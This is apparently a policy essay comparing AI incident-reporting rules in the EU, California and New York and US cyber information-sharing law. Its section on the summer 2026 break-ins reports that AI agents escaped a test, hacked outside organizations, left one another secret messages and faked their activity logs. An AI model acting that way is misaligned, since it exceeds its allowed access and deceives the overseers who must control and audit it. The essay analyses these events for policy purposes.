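In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but doesn't specify a number of days. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does. The Code is voluntary, and providers can show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A provider that hasn't signed the Code still has to report under the Act, but must decide for itself what counts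 as undue delay.

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| California | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovery | Police or another suitable authority |
| California | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Office of Emergency Services |
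| New York, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| New York, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovery | Police or another suitable authority |
| New York, from January 1, 2027 | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or another schedule the office agrees to | The same new office |
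| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days after awareness | The same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days after awareness | The same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days after awareness | The same |

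The EU, California and New York count the reporting deadline from different points. In the EU, the time runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains for critical infrastructure. In California, it runs from discovery, which a cautious lawyer could place at the end of a long internal investigation. New York's wording mostly prevents that delay, since a developer with strong evidence of an incident can't wait for the investigation's final report.

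The regimes also differ in how much detail they require. The California and New York forms cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer may amend its report later but doesn't have to, so the state could receive only a single paragraph. Signatories of the EU Code must update their first report at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. They then have 60 days to send a final report, which includes an analysis of the cause.

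### Risks from models that stay inside the company

California and New York also require large frontier developers to send them summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, so that the states learn about some risks before an incident occurs. A company might use an unreleased model to write code or run experiments, sometimes with fewer safeguards than it applies to models for customers. Arnold and Llerena expect the models companies use internally to be the most capable, and they think the gap between internal and public models may grow.

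In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI also said it had paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls. The summaries are meant to tell officials about similar findings even when a company would rather not announce them.

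The duty is to summarize "any assessment", so a company that has made no assessment has nothing to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty like this gives companies a reason to skip risk assessments, or do them badly, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for them. A large developer must follow the commitments on internal use in its published safety framework, which limits the damage somewhat, but the developer writes that framework itself.

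The New York State Senate's bill lets the new office pass the summaries to other government bodies. The California Legislature left the summaries out of the provision that lets officials pass on incident reports, and it told the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to them to staff with a specific need to know. New York's rule is better. Arnold and Llerena find limits like California's confusing, because information about internal use is among the most relevant to national security and federal officials would have to respond to it.

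The EU's nearest equivalent is the model report. According to the law firm BCLP, Code signatories give this report to the AI Office before they place a model on the market. A company that only uses a model internally never reaches the point when the report is due.

### Stolen weights on a Monday

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027, engineers at a large frontier developer find that an outsider copied the weights of its best model over the weekend. The company sells the model in California, New York and the EU, and it has signed the EU Code. No one has been harmed yet.

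California does not require developers to report a theft of model weights that causes no death or bodily injury. The other three kinds of critical safety incident on the state's list involve a catastrophe, a loss of control that hurts someone, or deception by the model, so the theft alone doesn't qualify. The 24-hour rule doesn't require a report either, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

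New York doesn't require a report either, for the same reason. Its reasonable-belief rule can require an earlier report, but this theft still doesn't count as a critical safety incident because the engineers have no reason to believe it injured anyone.

The EU Code does require a report, and the company has until Saturday, February 6, to send its first one to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. If it hadn't signed the Code, its lawyers could argue that the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't cover a theft that has hurt nobody.

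Now suppose the thief uses the model to attack a hospital, a patient dies, and the developer learns of the connection at 9 a.m. on Monday, February 22.

| Regime | After the theft | After the death |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report | Office of Emergency Services by March 9 |
| New York | No report | The new state office by 9 a.m. on February 25 |
| EU Code | AI Office by February 6 | AI Office by March 4, or by February 24 if the attack also caused serious and irreversible disruption at the hospital |

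If more patients were in danger, both states would also require a call to the police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on February 23.

These later dates matter only if the developer finds out that its model was used. A thief who runs a stolen model on private machines leaves the developer no logs, and the hospital may never learn which model was used in the attack. The first Monday may be the only time anyone could have given the state useful information. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have handled this case better, because it required developers to report weight theft that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

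### The break-ins of summer 2026

In 2026 the public learned that AI agents from several developers had broken into other organizations' systems. These break-ins were the first serious test of California's definitions.

| Incident | When the public learned of it | Who made it public | Report required in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face in July | July 16 and 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | No, according to the state |
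| Anthropic and Meta models enter outside organizations' systems | Days after OpenAI's announcement | The companies | Apparently not |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website in May | By September | Reuters | Apparently not |
| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face and hijack user accounts in May | September 17 | The press | Apparently not |
| OpenAI agents access Census Bureau and SEC data and try to hack an Education Department website | September 25 | OpenAI | Apparently not |

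The July attack is the best documented. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had breached its systems, and OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own. Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures in the days that followed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) revealed the earlier probing of Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incidents involving government websites, which DiMolfetta (2026) covered in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*. Public accounts of these incidents don't mention a compulsory report to any government under an AI law.

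At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the July attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The attack injured nobody, so only the category for deceptive models could apply, and whether it did is less clear than Snow's answer suggests.

Arnold and Llerena went through its elements in July. The models may have deceived OpenAI, though outsiders didn't yet know whether they had tried to hide anything. The behavior arguably occurred outside any test designed to provoke it, since OpenAI was measuring hacking skill in a closed environment and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought a materially higher catastrophic risk would be the hardest element to show, because the attack had done limited financial damage and no physical harm.

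In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had given access, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This is strong evidence of deception, but it came out about two weeks after Snow gave his answer. On catastrophic risk, the statute lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the July attack had both features. The remaining dispute is whether the attack showed a higher risk of an event with more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. A reasonable official could answer either way, but would want a detailed report before deciding. Arnold and Llerena complain that the law makes the developer decide this question before it is required to send such a report.

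The EU Code probably called for a report on the July attack. OpenAI has signed the Code, which gives signatories five days to report cyberattacks involving their models. OpenAI knew by July 21 at the latest that its models were responsible, so the deadline would have been July 26 at the latest. The Act's duties depend on whether a model is on the EU market. One of the two models was unreleased, but the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a commercial product. The AI Office does not appear to have said whether it received a report.

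The May incidents are the best argument for wider reporting triggers. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity that month. A 15-day reporting duty that covered such activity would have required a report to state officials by mid-June, about a month before the main attack on Hugging Face. It is less certain that anyone would have warned Hugging Face, since California doesn't require its officials to warn likely victims.

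Data protection law, which is older, did produce a report in September. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a breach, reported to Spain's data protection agency, in which an AI agent allegedly accessed personal data. Data protection law depends on whether someone's personal data was exposed, so nobody has to prove that a model was deceptive or out of control.

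### Narrow triggers and vague ones

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They would also require reports of any event that reveals unexpected behavior, advanced skills in fields such as biology and hacking, or a failure of a company's security. They want agencies to be able to change which events must be reported, because an event that is surprising in 2026 may be routine by 2028.

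California officials have defended SB 53 as it is. The governor's office said that the law was "designed to be updated". The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state did not intend it to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But critics have not asked for every incident to be reported, and an agent swarm that breaks out of a test and attacks another company is far more serious than a stolen laptop. Since the attack, even OpenAI, whose leadership opposed SB 1047, has asked California to strengthen SB 53.

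Wider triggers could force engineers to write to officials in the middle of an emergency, and could flood an agency with trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first, with the details after the company has dealt with the problem. For less urgent events, they would accept periodic reports, which could be anonymous and combined. Under that arrangement, a few dozen extra notices a year seem a small burden.

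The EU has the opposite problem. Its Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, meaning a finished product, that directly or indirectly leads to outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. That definition works for a medical device that gives a wrong dose, but it's much less clear how it applies when the incident involves a general-purpose model that thousands of companies use in different products, or when thieves take the weights and nobody has been hurt yet. The Code adds cybersecurity breaches, but much still depends on how "serious" is interpreted. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open, and this gap gives providers some leeway.

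Providers could report doubtful cases to be safe. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether that will hold in practice. A loose definition can also cover kinds of incident that nobody foresaw, whereas California's fairly precise definition did not cover the first big case. The AI Office could clear up much of the vagueness by publishing ten or twenty worked examples, including a theft of model weights.

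### Unreported incidents and understaffed agencies

The strongest evidence of under-reporting comes from a lawsuit that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but had made only 27 of those cases public, about a third (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). These are allegations, and many of the cases may have been minor.

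Bonta sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His office had subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports his objection that the company answered with blog posts, other public information and redacted documents, without disclosing "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The investigation still produced a number that the incident-reporting system had not. Arnold and Llerena argue for investigative powers because officials often don't know which details they need until after a serious event.

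The independent investigation by METR and Redwood was also limited. OpenAI let them examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had seen irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. In July, Arnold and Llerena asked whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before the attack. The public learned much of the answer from journalists in September.

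Reports also need to go to people who can act on them. California sends its reports to an agency best known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. The agency's staff must review the reports but may lack the expertise to challenge a company's account of what its model did. Arnold and Llerena doubt that states have the resources, expertise or political legitimacy to handle national security matters. They recommend hiring staff, getting help from outside auditors, and passing reports to federal officials.

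Large developers will pay for New York's new office, which partly addresses the staffing problem. The office will also be part of a department that already requires banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. The department's examiners can recognize an evasive report, but they will need colleagues who understand model training.

### What the first reports have shown

California's reporting requirement has been in force since January 1, 2026, but the public has learned almost nothing from it. The Office of Emergency Services does not appear to have said how many reports it has received. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the office has received no reports, outsiders can't tell whether nothing serious happened, the definitions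 were too narrow, or companies broke the law.

California's office must publish anonymized, combined information about incidents every year from January 1, 2027, and New York's must do so from 2028. Legislators will learn little from a count alone. California's first report would help them more if it also included how many events companies had asked about and decided not to report, and why, because those cases would show where the definitions fail. In Europe, the Commission has had its enforcement powers over these models only since August, and it does not appear to have published any figures on incidents.

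### Shared alerts under the Paris Call

A report to one government doesn't necessarily reach the others. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised, among other things, to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

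In the stolen-weights case, an alert from the developer could reach Canadian officials, who are not entitled to a report under any of the three regimes. It might also reach rival companies in time for them to check whether the same thief had been in their networks. Google would have to hear about the theft through the Frontier Model Forum, to which it and OpenAI both belong. American agencies would depend on the company or on a separate agreement with Europe. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU governments exchange confidential information with non-EU countries that have made suitable agreements.

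The Paris Call has no deadlines. A company that sent its alert two months after the theft would still have kept its promise.

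## Protecting those who share and what they share

The companies that signed the Paris Call can decide for themselves when to send an alert. Most will ask their lawyers first, and the lawyers often have good reasons to advise waiting.

### Why companies hold back

The bank whose security team used an AI model to find a flaw in a free software library that reads scanned checks could be sued if it warns other banks. The maker of the affected payments program may sue it for driving customers away, and people whose checks appear in the evidence may sue over privacy. Because banks compete with one another, a meeting at which they agree to avoid a supplier could also look like collusion under antitrust law.

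A bank that reports a flaw to the government faces other risks. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, New York's financial regulator has advised firms to review how quickly they find and fix flaws, so a frank report could give a supervisor evidence that the bank was slow. Once an agency holds the report, a journalist or rival can request it under public-records law. The report may also describe how the bank's systems work, and a company that reveals a trade secret without any promise of confidentiality can lose legal protection for it. The flaw may also leak before anyone has patched it.

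An AI developer has all these worries, and it also has to admit that its own safeguards failed when it reports a jailbreak, whereas the bank is reporting a flaw in someone else's software.

### What the 2015 Sharing Act covers

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to remove most of these legal risks. The Act protects only two kinds of information, both defined in section 650 of title 6 of the US Code.

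A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify such things as a security vulnerability, a way to exploit one or defeat a security control, suspicious probing of a network, the signals attackers use to control hijacked machines, and the harm an incident has caused or could cause. The term also covers any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing that attribute.

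A "defensive measure" is anything applied to a computer system, or to the information on it, that detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The term excludes anything that destroys or substantially harms someone else's system without consent, so hacking back at an attacker doesn't qualify.

A "cybersecurity threat" is an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorized effort to damage the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. Congress excluded speech protected by the First Amendment and actions that only violate a consumer's terms of service or license. The second exclusion matters a great deal for AI because people who misuse a model often do it through an ordinary account.

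A company also has to meet several conditions:

- It must share for a cybersecurity purpose, meaning to protect a system or its information.
- It must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.
- It must guard what it receives and respect any lawful limits the sender has placed on its use.
- To be immune from lawsuits when it sends information to the federal government electronically, it must generally use the process run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). There are exceptions for follow-up discussions and for talks with the company's own federal regulator.

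The last condition complicates reporting to Gold Eagle, which the Treasury leads. The U.S. Code lists the Treasury among seven "appropriate Federal entities", but that doesn't make it the point of entry for reports. CISA is part of DHS, so someone who sends a report through CISA's platform has a good claim to immunity, while someone who emails a Treasury official has a much weaker one.

DHS also runs an older program, Automated Indicator Sharing, in which participants' computers exchange indicators directly. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the program defines an indicator as a sign that an attack is imminent, under way or may already have succeeded. A flaw that nobody has exploited yet would fit the Act's definition but not the program's. The program works well for sharing malicious web addresses but less well for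 jailbreaks, which need some explanation.

### What each protection does

| Worry | What the Act provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss suits over monitoring a network, or over sharing or receiving indicators and defensive measures | People can still sue over the breach itself or a faulty product |
| Antitrust law | Competitors may exchange indicators, defensive measures and help | No price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up markets |
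| Regulators | Governments can't use the information for enforcement against lawful activities | It can inform new cybersecurity rules |
| Public-records requests | Shared information is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws | Agencies may hold the same facts from another source |
| Trade secrets | Sharing with the government doesn't waive legal protection | The company has to mark the information as proprietary to get the fullest protection |
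| Leaks | Recipients must secure what they receive | No law can make a leaked flaw secret again |

The Act authorizes companies to use defensive measures, but its immunity section, U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), covers monitoring and the sharing or receipt of information. A hospital that crashes its own records system by installing a patch therefore shouldn't count on the Act if a patient sues. The Congressional Research Service and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* both describe the immunity more broadly, as reaching companies that use defensive measures.

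### Two lapses and a series of short extensions

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years. Since those ten years ended, companies have rarely known whether the protections would last beyond the next few months.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The original term ended, and the Act lapsed for six weeks |
| November 2025 | Congress restored it for a short period |
| End of January 2026 | It lapsed again |
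| Early February 2026 | Congress extended it to September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry to December 11, 2026 |
| December 8, 2026 | House lawmakers introduced another stopgap bill with a further extension |

*The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the dates of the lapses. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the September extension. The December bill would fund the government through March 19, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending* (Matishak, 2026). The protections will lapse again on December 11 unless Congress acts first.

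Hardly anyone in Congress opposes the Act itself. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants any long extension to include an amendment that would stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He accuses CISA, the agency, of trying to influence what people could post about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, says Paul has confused the agency with the law that has the same initials. The Act already excludes protected speech from its definition of a threat, but this would not satisfy Paul because he wants to limit what officials do outside the Act.

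Peters has proposed two bills that would extend the Act through fiscal 2035, and a House committee unanimously approved a similar one. The Trump administration also wants a straightforward extension. Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on November 1 to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Only the House version included one. The dispute may ease in 2027, when Matishak expects Democrats to take over the Senate committee under Senator Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored one of Peters's bills.

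### What happened to sharing during the lapses

The Congressional Research Service warned in May 2026 that without the Act, companies might share less and the market for some cybersecurity services might collapse. The Act's two lapses offer a partial test of that warning. The market did not collapse, but CNAS found that uncertainty slowed sharing. The chief security officer of Health-ISAC, the health sector's information sharing center, saw companies become less willing to share with the federal government and less information come back from it. A software trade group reported that its members brought in lawyers more often before sharing.

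Michael Daniel runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange intelligence. He told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. That harm would be hard to measure, because nobody records which companies considered joining and decided not to.

This evidence is mostly the impressions of people who want the Act renewed, and other events make it harder to interpret. The first lapse overlapped with a government shutdown, and Daniel attributes a drop in CISA's alerts over the following year to cuts in staff and funding. The same causes could explain some of the silence that Health-ISAC noticed. The lapses were also short, and established partners may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law. The Act still protects information that companies shared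 before a lapse, but a company that shares during one has to guess whether Congress will extend protection retroactively, as one of Peters's bills would have done for the 2025 gap.

A lapse in 2026 or 2027 would probably do more damage than the earlier ones. Gold Eagle did not exist then, and it depends on companies that have never worked with the clearinghouse. CNAS favors making the Act permanent and letting Congress amend it as needed, since ten years of deadlines have produced uncertainty but no reform. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal of the current text, followed by an update for AI. Either would be much better than another three-month extension.

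### Testing five kinds of AI information

Congressional Research Service points out that the Act does not specifically address AI. Whether that matters depends on what a company wants to share.

| Information | Does the Act protect sharing it? |
|---|---|
| A software flaw found by AI | Clearly |
| A patch | Clearly |
| A method of misusing a model | Doubtful; depends on what the misuse harms |
| Evidence of an attempt to steal weights | Clearly, if the thief attacked a computer system |
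| A finding that a model can help attackers | Doubtful; probably not, unless it includes specific flaws or techniques |

The check-reading flaw is a security vulnerability no matter how the bank found it. A working exploit also qualifies, because the definition includes ways of exploiting a vulnerability. The bank should still send only what people need to understand the flaw. If it attaches a folder of customers' checks, it fails the condition on personal information. The Act doesn't excuse a researcher who found the flaw by breaking into someone else's server.

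A patch fits the definition of a defensive measure almost exactly, and the two volunteers who maintain the library can send it to anyone. But a tool that enters strangers' computers and installs the patch without permission could fall under the exclusion for measures that harm other people's systems or give unauthorized access to them.

Methods of misusing a model are much harder to classify. If a hidden instruction in an email makes an AI assistant forward a company's files to an outsider, the method threatens the confidentiality of information on a computer system, so the Act should cover it. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous virus also defeats a safeguard, but that safeguard protects people from disease, and the Act defines a security control as something that protects computer systems and their information. The computer keeps working normally and nobody's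 data escapes. A jailbreak that produces hacking tools falls in between, because a lawyer could argue that it is an attribute of a threat to other systems.

Distillation raises a similar problem because a rival that sends millions of questions through paid accounts may be breaking only the terms of service. The exclusion mentions consumer terms, so it might not apply to a business contract, but a company would be relying on an argument that courts may not have tested. Daniel thinks the present definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, though he would "absolutely" add distillation attacks to them.

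Model weights are information stored on a computer, so an outsider's attempt to copy them is a threat to confidentiality. A developer can share the attacker's internet addresses, malicious software and methods. It can also name a suspected employee if the name is directly related to the threat. The case for sharing would be weaker if a spy only photographed a whiteboard, because the spy would not have acted on or through an information system.

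A finding about dangerous capabilities fits the Act's definition worst. Suppose a developer discovers that its unreleased model can break into 70 percent of a set of test networks. The result doesn't identify a flaw in any real product, and no attack has taken place. The developer could rely on the catch-all, since someone may use the model in an attack, but that stretches the definition from threats to tools that might create them. The Act should cover any parts of the developer's report that describe particular flaws or techniques. It would not cover a finding that the model helps with biological weapons.

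The administration may read the Act more broadly, because it cited the Act as one ground for withholding its framework for testing frontier models. If a court accepted that argument, developers would have more reason to think the Act covers their reports about capabilities. For now, the Act protects routine cybersecurity information well but gives the least protection to the early warnings that governments most want from frontier developers. Congress could fix this by adding descriptions of AI misuse and of models' hacking capabilities to the list of indicators, with the same conditions on purpose and personal information.

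### The lost protections of the advisory councils

Companies also want to discuss problems that don't fit into a report. From 2006, many did so through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), where owners of power stations, hospitals and other critical systems met federal officials in private. DHS ended CIPAC with a notice dated March 12, 2025, according to CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)*.

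The effect was easier to see than that of the Act's lapses. The oil and natural gas sector stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until DHS could restore legal protections, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) from FDD, a national security research institute.

On July 1, 2026, DHS replaced CIPAC with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It has councils for single sectors, multiple sectors, industries and regions. Industries chose their own representatives under CIPAC, but CISA's director now makes the final decision on members. A council on AI threats could bring hospitals, banks and software makers together, which would partly make up for the missing AI-ISAC.

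FDD says ANCHOR-CI kept CIPAC's legal protections, but Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections. The security chief of Health-ISAC and an official at its counterpart for water utilities voiced concern about the gap. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the old protections let executives discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure.

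The two sides may mean different things by "protections". DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) exempted CIPAC from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires open meetings, public notice and balanced membership. ANCHOR-CI has the same exemption. A former CISA employee, writing in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, treats that exemption as CIPAC's legal basis and says it never protected records from the Freedom of Information Act.

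Congress has given cabinet secretaries the power to close a meeting to the public, but they generally can't suspend antitrust law or stop a customer from suing. So the protection that executives remember was probably narrower than they thought, and mainly kept their discussions private. Executives will still say less if they believe they have lost it.

A former DHS official told CyberScoop's *Sources* that the 2015 Act covers only "one to one" conversations between a company and the government, while CIPAC covered whole groups. The Act's text does not limit the number of recipients, and its antitrust provision is plainly written for sharing among several companies. The real difficulty is that frank discussion soon moves beyond indicators and defensive measures. An executive who says "we can't afford to replace this system until 2028" has told the government something useful that the Act probably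 doesn't cover.

### Contracts as a partial substitute

If the Act lapses or doesn't apply, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests relying on the contract terms for taking part in Gold Eagle or a private program. A good contract would specify who may see a report, what they may do with it, how soon they must delete the details, and whom they must tell about a leak.

A contract binds only the people who sign it, so the bank and the maker of the payments program could agree not to sue each other, but they couldn't sign away a customer's right to sue. Contracts also can't exempt competitors from antitrust law or agencies from public-records law. An agency's promise of privacy can still help, because the Supreme Court held in 2019 that an exemption in the federal public-records law covers commercial information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under such a promise.

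Contracts are most useful for the doubtful items in the test. A developer that wants to share a jailbreak with five rivals can have all five sign the same short agreement, as long as someone has drafted it before an emergency.

### Keeping the information itself secret

The White House order calls for "appropriate" confidentiality, insider-risk and nondisclosure terms when developers give the government access to covered frontier models. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or misuses a model. Sensible precautions would include a short list of approved testers, a log of everything they do, and a rule that no single person can copy the weights. The order leaves these details to the framework. Because the order creates no enforceable rights, a developer whose model leaked would need to rely on a contract.

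These requirements appear only in the section on testing models, not in the one that created Gold Eagle, although a collection of unpatched flaws would be at least as attractive to a thief. Officials can still adopt the same precautions for the clearinghouse, and should say publicly that they have.

Classification, the strictest option, limits information to people with security clearances who need it for their work, and anyone who discloses it can face prosecution. This is reasonable for the government's test tasks or for a warning that would expose a spy, but it is a bad way to warn a rural hospital, which probably employs nobody with a clearance. The 2015 Act requires agencies to have procedures for sharing threat information in both classified and unclassified form, so officials can keep the source secret and still tell the hospital which image format to block.

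Most security teams use the lighter Traffic Light Protocol. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains its four labels, one of which (amber) also has a stricter variant. Information about the check-reading flaw could carry each of them in turn:

| Label | Who may see the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals in the exchange | The working exploit, which the bank shows to an analyst and the two volunteers |
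| Amber+Strict | The recipient's own organization | The draft patch, for engineers at the payments company |
| Amber | The organization and those of its clients that need it | A temporary defense for the 300 banks that use the program |
| Green | The wider community, but not the public | A warning to every member of a banking ISAC |
| Clear | Anyone | The public notice, once the patch is ready |

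WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) carries the "clear" label, so a water company can share it publicly. The labels are conventions, and ignoring one usually breaks trust rather than the law. The 2015 Act gives them some legal force, because companies that receive indicators under it must respect the sender's lawful restrictions. A label alone doesn't entitle an agency to refuse a public-records request.

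California's SB 53 addresses that problem by exempting incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and employees' reports from the state's public-records law. Officials who pass reports on to other parts of government must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. These protections should reassure companies, but the exemption covers whole documents, including harmless facts such as the date of an incident. The law's rule for published safety documents is better. A developer may redact them to protect secrets or safety, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

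### Secrecy and public accountability

Each of these protections disadvantages people outside the exchange. Someone whose private data a company shared may be unable to sue, and a journalist can't read the file to find out what went wrong. Closed councils could also let a few large companies shape policy without their smaller competitors knowing. ANCHOR-CI's meetings are closed to the public, but CISA must post their agendas, according to AFCEA, an association for people who work in defense and security technology. An agenda shows that officials discussed AI threats but not whose advice they took. FDD wants CISA to publish its eligibility rules and explain how it chooses members. Doing so would not reveal any security flaws.

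Independent inspectors can check some matters that the public can't. The Congressional Research Service notes that privacy was a main concern when Congress debated the Act in 2015, and that recent inspector general reviews have not found any personal information shared in violation of it. These findings are better evidence than an agency's assurance, and the inspectors did not need to publish the indicators to reach them. Inspectors could review ANCHOR-CI and Gold Eagle in a similar way.

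Technical details should also stay secret only as long as publishing them would be dangerous. A description of the check-reading flaw could help a thief on the day the bank finds it. A year after nearly every bank has installed the patch, the description is mostly useful to researchers studying why the flaw lasted so long. A rule could keep technical details confidential until a set time after the patch, and require an official to give reasons for any extension. Companies would know in advance when their reports might become public, and could ask to have trade secrets removed.

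Findings about dangerous capabilities are harder to handle, because no patch ends the danger. If a model can write exploits that defeat a common type of software, officials may have good reason to keep the details secret for years. During that time, legislators with clearances should be able to read the details and the government's reasons for keeping them secret.

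## Balancing safety and innovation

Legal protections make it less burdensome for developers to cooperate with the government. Nearly everything else in a framework adds to their burden, through staff time, later launches, fines, or lost customers. Drafters control most of this burden by deciding whether companies must take part, how long they must wait before release, how much they are fined for breaking the rules, and how many governments they answer to.

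### Voluntary rules, binding rules and delay

Officials can write a voluntary framework in weeks and drop a bad one just as quickly, but the burden falls on the companies that cooperate. A developer that submits its model under Executive Order 14409 may wait a month to launch, while a rival that doesn't take part can launch at once. The Congressional Research Service points out that the developer may also face more probing questions about the model's architecture and training data. A binding rule applies to both companies, but a legislature has to pass it, and it may stay in force long after the technology has changed.

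Technology executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump on September 29. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised outside evaluations, board committees to review progress, and controls to stop their models from hacking. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it.

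The cost of a delay depends partly on how long a developer's lead lasts. The best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to the British estimate. Suppose a new closed model would earn $1 billion, spread evenly over its first year.

| Length of review | Share of a four-to-seven-month lead | Revenue postponed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 to 12 percent | $38 million |
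| 30 days | 14 to 25 percent | $82 million |
| 90 days | 43 to 75 percent | $247 million |

These are upper limits, because a company can run its own tests during the review and would keep most of its customers after a month's delay. But losing ninety days would seriously hurt a developer whose rivals release a new model every few months.

Delaying a model's release improves security only if somebody uses the time. During the order's review period, the government has the model but banks and hospitals don't. Defenders get most of their head start in the next stage, when trusted partners get the model before the public does. The public debate in May 2026 was almost entirely about the review period.

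### The case for lighter rules

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until late March 2026, has been the most influential advocate of lighter rules. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, he believes that federal regulation would slow American companies in a race with China and delay the benefits of AI. He also worried that even a voluntary review might work as a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

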